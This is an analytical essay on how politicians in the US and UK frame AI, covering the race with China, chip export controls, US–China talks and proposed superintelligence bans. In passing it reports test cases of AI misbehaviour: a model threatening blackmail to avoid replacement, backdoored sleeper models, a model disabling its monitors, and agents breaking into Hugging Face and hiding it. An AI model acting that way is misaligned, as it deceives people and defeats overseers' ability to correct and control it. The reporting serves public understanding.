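The larger grants have mostly gone to other fields. In October 2026 the energy department awarded $159 million to twelve second-phase projects, each described in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. They include work on fusion, rare-earth elements and particle accelerators. Of the two in biology, one will predict and design enzymes, and the other will collect data on RNA for hardier crops and useful microbes. Both might eventually help medicine, but neither has a disease as its stated aim. The lack of cures is only weak evidence against the programme, because one wouldn't expect the energy department to lead on medicine, and the health department had been part of Genesis for only a few months. Still, in late 2026 officials could only hope that Genesis would cure disease.

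Congress also wanted to spend less than the White House did. FedScoop reported that both chambers had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the energy department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate committee had proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Lawmakers can favour cures and still reject a particular budget, so we can infer little from these decisions about what they expect from AI.

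### Why officials rarely stop at medicine

Hardly anyone opposes curing cancer, so an official who promises cures wins goodwill without taking a side on disputed questions such as whether to license developers or sell chips abroad. Trump can cite cancer when he promises to speed up data centres, and Lake can cite medical progress before asking for a ban. To argue for these policies, both have to add something about rivals or danger.

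Narayan spoke for the Labour government near the end of the December 2025 debate. He began with prosperity and investment, then promised new drugs and cures. In his next sentence he said Britain could not take these opportunities without making sure AI was safe. He spent much of the rest of the speech on existing laws, the testing of frontier models and the risks of chatbots, and ended by saying growth must not compromise security and safety.

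Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said that AI could raise productivity in overstretched public services, and named hospitals first. He then called the defence of the country "perhaps the most pressing issue". He said it was naive at best to think that hostile states would observe international rules on AI, and that Britain must not be left behind.

The debate was about AI safety, so speakers naturally mentioned the benefits only briefly. The Stargate announcement was a celebration that had no need to discuss danger, yet Trump asked about cancer only after he had talked about jobs and China.

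## AI as a matter of national security and a race with China

Ben Spencer told the House of Commons that Britain must not be left behind in AI. American officials often make this argument more forcefully. They say advanced AI will determine which countries have the strongest economies and armed forces. They expect China to build it whatever the United States does, so they think falling behind is more dangerous than moving too fast.

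On 25 June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Members argued for racing China, but several also asked what would happen if people lost control of AI, whichever country had built it.

### The case for a race

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, called AI the century's defining strategic asset and said the United States was in a new Cold War. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, said the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He wanted the government to pursue AI as urgently as it had pursued the atomic bomb. Jack Clark, a witness and a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the comparison was partly wrong because private companies had created modern AI. But he agreed that the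 essential resources should be in the United States.

For AI, those resources are mainly electricity and computing power. Torres said China built more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times as much as the United States. Clark estimated that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027. Here the security argument, like the argument for growth, supports building power stations and data centres quickly.

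Zach Nunn, a Republican, said China had tested a system called AI Commander that could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, which would be useful for invading Taiwan. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a think tank on defence strategy, was more worried that Chinese leaders would trust such a system too much and start a war they could not win, a danger that an American lead in AI would not remove.

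The case for racing depends on what happens if one side slows down. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and pauses for a year to make its systems safer. If China carries on, it catches up, and the United States has safer systems but no lead. The pause looks better if China pauses too, or if the United States can slow China down. Mark Beall, a witness who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, similarly said that what matters is the countries' relative speed, so the United States could preserve its lead partly by holding China back.

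Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. The AI commentator Zvi objected in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that if this is true, going faster won't leave China behind, because China will copy at the faster pace. If Mahnken is right, a pause would also reduce the American lead by less than in my example, because China would have fewer American advances to copy.

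Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, asked whether getting safety right would make the United States lose the race with China. Clark said he saw no conflict so far and pointed out that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Both may be right, because customers prefer reliable products, but a company that spends six months testing a finished model before releasing it also gives its rivals time to catch up.

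Members also used the race to argue for a wide range of policies, so a member's desire to beat China does little to predict which laws that member will support. Torres used it to oppose repealing clean energy tax credits, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, raised it when asking about a moratorium on state AI laws. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, used it to oppose deporting AI researchers and cutting science grants. Shontel Brown, another Democrat, used it to support apprenticeships.

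### How members came to discuss loss of control

Krishnamoorthi also discussed dangers beyond China in his opening statement. After warning about Chinese surveillance and an armed robot dog, he played a clip that he attributed to *The Matrix*. He said it showed people fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control".

He then said that China was trying to dominate AGI, which would inevitably seek to surveil and suppress Americans. This danger differs from a rogue army, which obeys nobody, because a Chinese system that spies on Americans could be doing exactly what Beijing wants. Better American technology might protect against Chinese spying, but it would not necessarily help against a rogue system and could even produce one.

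Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He wanted no AI, American or Chinese, to reach the public until "we know it is safe".

As he described it, the bill left the hardest questions open. Zvi agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to make sure AGI is aligned with human values or obeys human laws. Someone would also have to decide which values count. Clark later told the committee that AI reflects the society that builds it, and the hearing's premise was that American and Chinese values differ. A rule about release would also miss systems that companies use only internally, which could pose some of the greatest risks.

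Members returned most often to evidence that Clark provided. Anthropic had told its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company, and had given it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but that the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. The experiment shows that a model can do this, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

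Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him. Clark told him not to, because AI companies research this risk and publish their work. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that researchers had trained models to do something similar in response to a trigger word, and that checking one model for such behaviour would take an Anthropic team about a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better," which was reasonable, since companies can publish research on a problem without having solved it.

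Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about AI that could do its own research and rewrite its own programming, sometimes in ways people can't control. Clark replied that nobody would want the next AI to be designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail. Moran then asked which red line the United States must not let China cross. Beall answered that, for any country, the danger starts when a system at the level of AGI can build its own successors. Moran agreed about the red line, then said America had to win the race.

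Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether that could have global consequences even if the United States managed its own AI well. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers, but the transcript doesn't include any.

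Her questions expose a weakness in the case for a race. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would be in danger even if their own companies were ahead and careful. The United States therefore has a reason to want Chinese laboratories to be safer. Export controls might help here too, because a laboratory with fewer chips will probably take longer to build anything that dangerous. But the American government might still have to choose between keeping a safety technique secret and sharing it with a rival.

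By my count, four of the fourteen members who spoke, Democrats Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda and Republicans Dunn and Moran, raised the possibility that AI could act outside human control. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, though its author admitted that his optimism might be wishful thinking. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, called it the most "AGI-serious" congressional discussion in history. Both had hoped that Congress would take AGI more seriously, so they may have read too much into a few good questions. Zvi was less impressed and wrote that most of the talk was still about beating China, but this was one of the first hearings at which several members raised loss of control themselves rather than only hearing about it from witnesses.

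### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, in which he included military and geopolitical advantage. He considered this an old contest between great powers with new tools, and wanted the United States to win. The second was the race to build superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result.

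He put this more strongly in his written testimony, which the U.S. House of Representatives published. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", compared it to the Cuban missile crisis, and suggested that the United States and China might need a treaty. When he spoke to the committee, he left out the word "treaty" and proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He may have thought that a committee on competition with China would be more willing to consider talks than a treaty.

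Torres and Beall disagree about whether the builder of a superintelligence would control it. If the builder did control it, Torres is right that being first would bring enormous power, and a country might accept considerable risk to get there. Without control, the country would not gain that power, because the system would not be working for it. The blackmail experiment gives some support to Beall's worry, but it involved a much weaker system, and researchers might learn to prevent such behaviour before anyone builds a superintelligence.

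Governments would also find it hard to run the races separately because the same chips, data centres and researchers can serve both. Beall asked for deregulation, acceleration and faster military use of AI, which could bring superintelligence closer by attracting money and talent. He could reply that governments can spread the use of existing systems while watching for AI that builds its successors. Someone would then have to notice when a company has such AI. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure how likely people are to lose control of AI systems and how easily others could turn them into weapons.

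### Three dangers under one name

Officials use "national security" for at least three concerns about AI, and each supports different policies.

| Concern | Where the danger comes from | What government should do |
|---|---|---|
| China gets ahead | A rival government with better AI | Restrict chip exports, expand the power supply, speed up adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies |
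| Attackers misuse AI | Anyone who can obtain a capable model | Test models for hacking and biological weapons skills, protect them from theft, limit the publication of the most dangerous ones |
| People lose control of AI | The system itself, whoever built it | Test how models behave when someone tries to replace them, monitor AI that does AI research, talk to other governments |

A model that knows too little biology to help a terrorist might still resist being shut down, so the two risks need separate tests. Clark told Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, that the companies' voluntary agreements with the government covered weapons of mass destruction and some forms of cyberattack. He wanted federal testers to look at behaviour such as blackmail as well.

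The policies can also conflict. Beall warned that when American companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, Chinese developers can download them and run the models on chips they already have, which works against the chip controls. Publishing weights may also help attackers. But an official who wants the rest of the world to use American AI instead of Chinese AI has a reason to encourage publication, because it makes the models easy for foreign companies to adopt.

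On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. Krishnamoorthi's main reason was that the Chinese company DeepSeek stores users' data in China. Zvi pointed out that this isn't a problem if an agency runs the model on its own computers. The hidden triggers that Clark described to Dunn would be a better reason for the ban, because they could remain in the model wherever it runs.

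Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme military uses of AI. But he also said the United States had to win the race, because it would be hard to set rules if it were behind. Mahnken thought any such agreement was very far off. Officials who worry mainly about China might see a negotiated limit as a concession, while those who worry about controlling AI might see it as the reason to have a lead.

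### Chip export controls

Chip export controls are the main policy to result from the race argument. They ban companies from selling certain chips abroad or require them to get a government licence first. Clark said that competition in AI "fundamentally runs on compute", meaning computing power. The most advanced chips are also easier to restrict than ideas, because they are physical goods and very few companies can make them.

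Mahnken supported controls but doubted they would be enough. He said limits on nuclear exports had worked fairly well because the technology was well defined and few people understood it, but even those limits had only slowed its spread. AI chips are harder to guard. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in 2024. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location, and Beall recommended another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to stop the rentals.

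Two later bills would have gone further. In November 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would stop companies from exporting advanced AI chips to countries under an arms embargo while American customers are still waiting for them. A month later, Representative Brian Mast, also a Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports and keep hostile armed forces from getting AI that could help make weapons. Both men defended the bills at an event in June 2026 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say*, 2026).

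Mast argued that any chip sold for civilian use in China would also serve its armed forces. Banks compared selling chips to giving an enemy your best weapons in wartime, and hoped the United States would never send China any AI chips. But his own bill would block sales only until American demand had been met.

As of 26 June 2026, neither bill had become law. Both men said they had broad bipartisan support, and Mast partly blamed the delay on colleagues who he said didn't understand AI. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

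Meanwhile, the administration tightened the rules itself. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres in those countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

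Trump was still willing to sell China some chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Trump suggested that the United States could sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the best. But Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. That weakens one argument for selling, which is that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. It also suggests that export controls may slow China only temporarily.

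### How Chinese officials describe the risk

At the June hearing, Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about AI's risks. Wasil and Durgin had already collected statements by Chinese leaders that suggested otherwise. Official Chinese texts from late 2026 also mention risk repeatedly, mainly as a problem that countries share.

According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should cooperate to reduce AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had made a similar commitment in 2024, but it covered only nuclear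 weapons.

Xi's phrase "human control" could mean a commander's authority over a weapon, a company's ability to shut down a model, or the government's power over what AI says. Clark had told Congress that the main safeguard he saw in Chinese models was conformity with Communist Party doctrine. Chinese leaders may therefore want AI under control, but we don't know how much they worry about the loss of control that Tokuda described. China also benefits from looking responsible while the United States restricts Chinese access to chips.

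The two governments use different words for the technology. After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts, which are otherwise much the same. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, the American name doesn't mean the governments agreed to discuss machines that far exceed humans.

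### The US–China dialogue

The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, as part of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry listed it alongside tariffs and investment in a briefing covered by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel to alert each other to AI incidents.

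In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Later that month, Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI.

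The US and China would still have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

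Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished between accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks. A government may be willing to warn its rival about an accident, although doing so could reveal what its laboratories can build. It has much less reason to report an attack it ordered. A channel for such warnings between the two governments is therefore better suited to the danger of losing control of AI than to that of a hostile China. It may also help with misuse when the attackers are criminals whom both governments want to stop.

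The agreement resembles the narrow dialogue Beall had asked for, but lacks the verification measures he thought a deal would need. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the United States and China could achieve together. He thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up.

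The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November 2026. I could not confirm whether it took place. Because the talks are part of the trade negotiations, their future may also depend on a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027.

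## AI as a threat to human survival

Mark Beall and Jill Tokuda raised the risk of losing control of AI at a hearing about beating China. Other officials focus on that risk and care less about which country is ahead. They argue that AI may soon exceed human ability, that its makers cannot reliably control it, and that even a small chance of extinction justifies action. They include Bernie Sanders in the US Senate and, in the British Parliament, Labour MPs, a Conservative peer and a Welsh nationalist.

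### The argument

In the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another peer said that day that superintelligence would arrive between 2040 and 2045, if at all.

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the December 2025 debate on AI safety, gave a reason to expect transformative AI soon. He said AI companies openly aim to match or exceed the best human minds in every field, and are pursuing AI that can speed up their own research. If each model helps to build the next, progress could accelerate while the models become harder for people to check. The companies' ambitions do not show that they will succeed.

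Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the Commons in September 2026 that no company, government or individual knows how to control a superintelligent system. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he called superintelligence an entity rather than a tool, able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He imagined "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure.

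The usual explanation for why an AI system might resist its owners is what philosophers call the power-seeking argument. A system will fail at its task if somebody switches it off before it finishes, and it may do better with more money, computing power and access to other machines. A capable enough system might therefore avoid shutdown and gather resources whatever its task, even without malice.

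Mohamed offered examples of deception by existing AI. One system had claimed to be a person with a visual impairment to get a human's help. Meta's CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy, had made alliances and broken them when that was to its advantage. But Diplomacy players routinely betray one another, so an AI that learns to win will probably learn betrayal too. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru gave a more relevant example. Parallel Parliament records him telling MPs that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had caught an OpenAI model trying to disable the mechanisms that monitored it.

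By September 2026, Senator Sanders could point to harm outside the laboratory. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while looking for answers to an assignment. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says that more than 1,000 agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced.

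The attack supports part of his case, because a leading company failed to contain its agents and they did damage while pursuing a task people had given them. Sanders's office was less convincing when it also counted Anthropic among the companies whose AI had escaped human control. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models apparently reached the internet because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. The misconfigured test was a serious failure, but mostly a human one. Neither case shows that an AI could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

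Sanders also warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither would end humanity, and an AI catastrophe would do so only if people never regained control of the system, or if it killed nearly everyone before they did.

Representative Don Beyer says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is too large to ignore, so his argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely. We already think this way about smaller dangers. No regulator would approve an airliner with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on each flight, even though it would carry only a few hundred people.

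His argument works even though experts disagree widely about the odds. Mohamed quoted Geoffrey Hinton as putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent, more than 500 times Beyer's figure. But the argument still needs some reason to think the chance is nearer one in a thousand than one in a trillion, and a remedy that lowers the risk. If a country bans superintelligence and the developers move abroad, the danger may be just as great.

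Sanders no longer hedges this way. When he unveiled his bill, he said scientists had been clear that "AI is an existential threat to humanity", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Many scientists say this, but others disagree. At the Senate's 2023 briefings, senators heard from people who were very worried about severe harm and from others who were more optimistic, Roll Call reported.

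Some officials who fear extinction worry about people misusing AI as well as AI acting on its own. Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, said a year later that he and his colleagues were still gathering data on how to stop AI from giving out instructions for better chemical or biological weapons, a problem he called complicated. Representative Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the bill, warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". A ban on building superintelligence would address both dangers, but testing whether a model obeys its users would not address misuse.

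### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, did more than any other head of government to make AI's threat to human survival an official concern. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he cited the extinction statement and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

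A week later he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, and that developers might have trouble making AI do what people intend.

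The declaration does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it contains no ban, licensing scheme or binding duty on companies. Governments promised to study the risks together, develop policies at home and meet again. This vagueness probably made it easier for rival governments to sign, since an official could agree with the whole text and still believe that the worst AI could do was help with a very large cyberattack.

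Sunak's government also founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In the December 2025 debate, Shockat Adam, an independent MP, recalled Sunak saying that AI companies could not be allowed to mark their own homework. Two years on, Mohamed pointed out that the institute still depended on the companies' goodwill.

The Labour government has since renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Adam complained that this shifted its attention from bias, discrimination and free expression to cybercrime, biological weapons and national security. But the institute kept loss of control on its list, so the change was worse for people worried about discrimination than for those worried about survival. Lake was more concerned about the summits. He said the later ones seemed to put economic benefits first, and he wanted Britain to bring the United States and China together again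 to discuss safety.

### The British government's position

In a written answer for the government on 17 December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She said the AI Security Institute would build up evidence on the risks, including loss of control. A month later, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the government was optimistic about AI but that advanced systems could lead to "serious security risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

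This formula includes no probability, date or description of the evidence that would persuade ministers to do more. They can use it to justify testing models, which the institute already does, or to explain why a ban would be premature.

Peers from both main parties have asked the government to do more about superintelligence. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative Lord Fairfax called it "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable, given a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

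MPs had received little encouragement in the December debate, held in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they do not vote on policy. Mohamed asked for a cross-party AI bill and complained that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked whether a bill would require developers to have frontier models evaluated before release. Narayan said the government did not speculate on legislation. He thought the state should regulate most AI at the point of use. In this he partly agreed with Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, who had compared regulating the technology to regulating wheels instead of cars.

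Regulating how AI is used makes sense for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it helps much less with loss of control, because a system can do harm before it has any users. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was involved.

### What these officials want now

Officials who worry about these dangers have proposed measures ranging from voluntary guidelines to life imprisonment. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, suggested that companies should register their advanced models with a federal agency, which could audit the models and issue licences. Senator Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, has proposed an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely loss of control and similar incidents are, according to a summary from her office. Representatives Josh Gottheimer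 and Mike Lawler want the government's standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely. They introduced that bill on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Common Dreams reports.

Three other proposals would give government much stronger powers.

| | Sanders–Casar bill (US) | Sobel bill (UK) | Amendment NC12 (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that exceeds people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage British security by evading or overpowering the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Data centres and the AI systems in them |
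| Trigger | Developing or deploying such AI; a pause on other advanced AI until safety rules exist | Building such AI deliberately or recklessly, deploying it, or automating AI research | An AI security or operational emergency |
| Enforcement | A new federal department; up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Inspections and suspension notices; up to life in prison; fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or £18 million if that is more | An order from a minister to shut down |

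#### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of "superintelligence" while preparing their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, defined it to include AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The first definition could therefore have covered a product already on the market. Three weeks later, Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human capabilities in most domains.

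The bill would still cover some weaker systems. Casar said it would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. Models have already deceived people in tests, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how officials measured these abilities. Developers would have to submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before public release.

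Sanders presents the pause as a way to hold companies to their promises. His office quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledging to stop or pause development if they could not make their systems safe. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Like Lake, he wants to ban superintelligence but still use AI to find cures.

Sanders and Casar unveiled the legislation on 23 September 2026, before it had a bill number. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on far milder rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A day earlier, President Trump had told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", though he was using the word for AI in general. Sanders and Casar hoped Democrats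 would make the bill a priority if the party won both chambers in the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

#### The Sobel bill

ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill. The published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state and sets no standard of intelligence. A system that excelled only at hacking might qualify. Outperforming every scientist would not be enough for a system that could not evade the police.

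Under the draft, developers would commit an offence if they set out to build such a system or recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so. A court would presume a substantial risk if their work had materially improved an AI's ability to independently hack computers, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. This presumption could affect ordinary commercial work, because making a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking. Ministers would have to tell developers which precautions to take, such as filtering training data. A developer who ignored these precautions could be presumed reckless, and neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code would be a defence.

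The draft would ban AI systems from doing AI research with substantial autonomy, the process Mohamed warned about. Inspectors could enter company premises and test models without letting the company watch. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule. After a conviction, the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

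The law would apply only to work done substantially in Britain, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. It could still affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, because the draft counts organisational steps as well as computing. To address development abroad, the government would have to seek an international ban and hold a ministerial meeting at least once every six months.

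Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. The government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government gave the same answer, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

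#### Amendment NC12

NC12 is intended for use if prevention fails. Alex Sobel proposed the amendment to a government cyber security bill earlier in 2026. It would let the government create "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* lists more than ten MPs from several parties as supporters. Computer Weekly reports that the powers are intended for a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security.

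This is the easiest of the three proposals to defend, since it bans no research and a minister would use it only in an emergency. But it might come too late, because someone would first have to notice the emergency, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its own. Turning off British data centres would not stop a system that had already copied itself abroad, and it could cut off hospitals and banks that rely on the same data centres.

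The Commons has since passed the cyber security bill, after rejecting several other amendments listed in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It is unclear whether MPs voted on NC12. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by late August 2026 peers were proposing their own changes for the bill's committee stage in the Lords, so a peer could still propose a similar power.

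### Objections

#### The danger is speculative

No AI has come close to ending humanity, and some people in the industry think none will. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, told senators she did not consider AI an existential risk. Wrigley argued in Westminster Hall that today's systems mostly recognise patterns and that general AI is "a whole new question".

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the power-seeking argument. Researchers have proved, for simplified situations, that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to keep its options open, which usually includes staying switched on. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, Thorstad argues that such results fall well short of establishing that real AI systems will try to disempower humanity. A theorem about most possible goals is little evidence of which goals training produces, because developers don't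 choose them at random. An agent that would rather finish its task is also far from one that would overthrow a government.

Officials can reply that they rely on what AI systems have done, not on theorems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had sought access that nobody had given them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, adds that if governments wait for concrete harm before regulating frontier AI, they will almost certainly be too late. That is a good reason to prepare, but it applies to any imagined catastrophe, so it can't show how likely this one is. I think Thorstad's criticism counts strongly against confident predictions of doom. It weakens Beyer's argument much less, because flaws in a proof that catastrophe will happen are not evidence that it won't.

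#### It distracts from present harms

Axios reports that some critics see talk of doom as more hype for the AI industry and want society to focus on AI's human-scale effects. Parliament has limited time to discuss AI. Backbenchers in the Westminster Hall debate had three minutes each, and Sarah Russell, a Labour MP who began by saying how little anyone understands these models, ran out of time before finishing her points about sexism in AI.

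But that debate suggests the distraction is small. Although Mohamed spent much of his opening speech on loss of control and extinction, most of the other speakers talked about chatbots, fraud, deepfakes, children or copyright. The minister's most specific promises were also about present harms, such as a new offence covering AI models designed to produce child abuse images. Sanders campaigned against both job losses and superintelligence within a year. The objection applies more strongly to remedies. Sobel's bill would not help a novelist whose books a company had copied, and the AI Security Institute's change of name shows that a government can keep loss of control on its agenda while paying less attention to discrimination.

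#### It helps the largest companies

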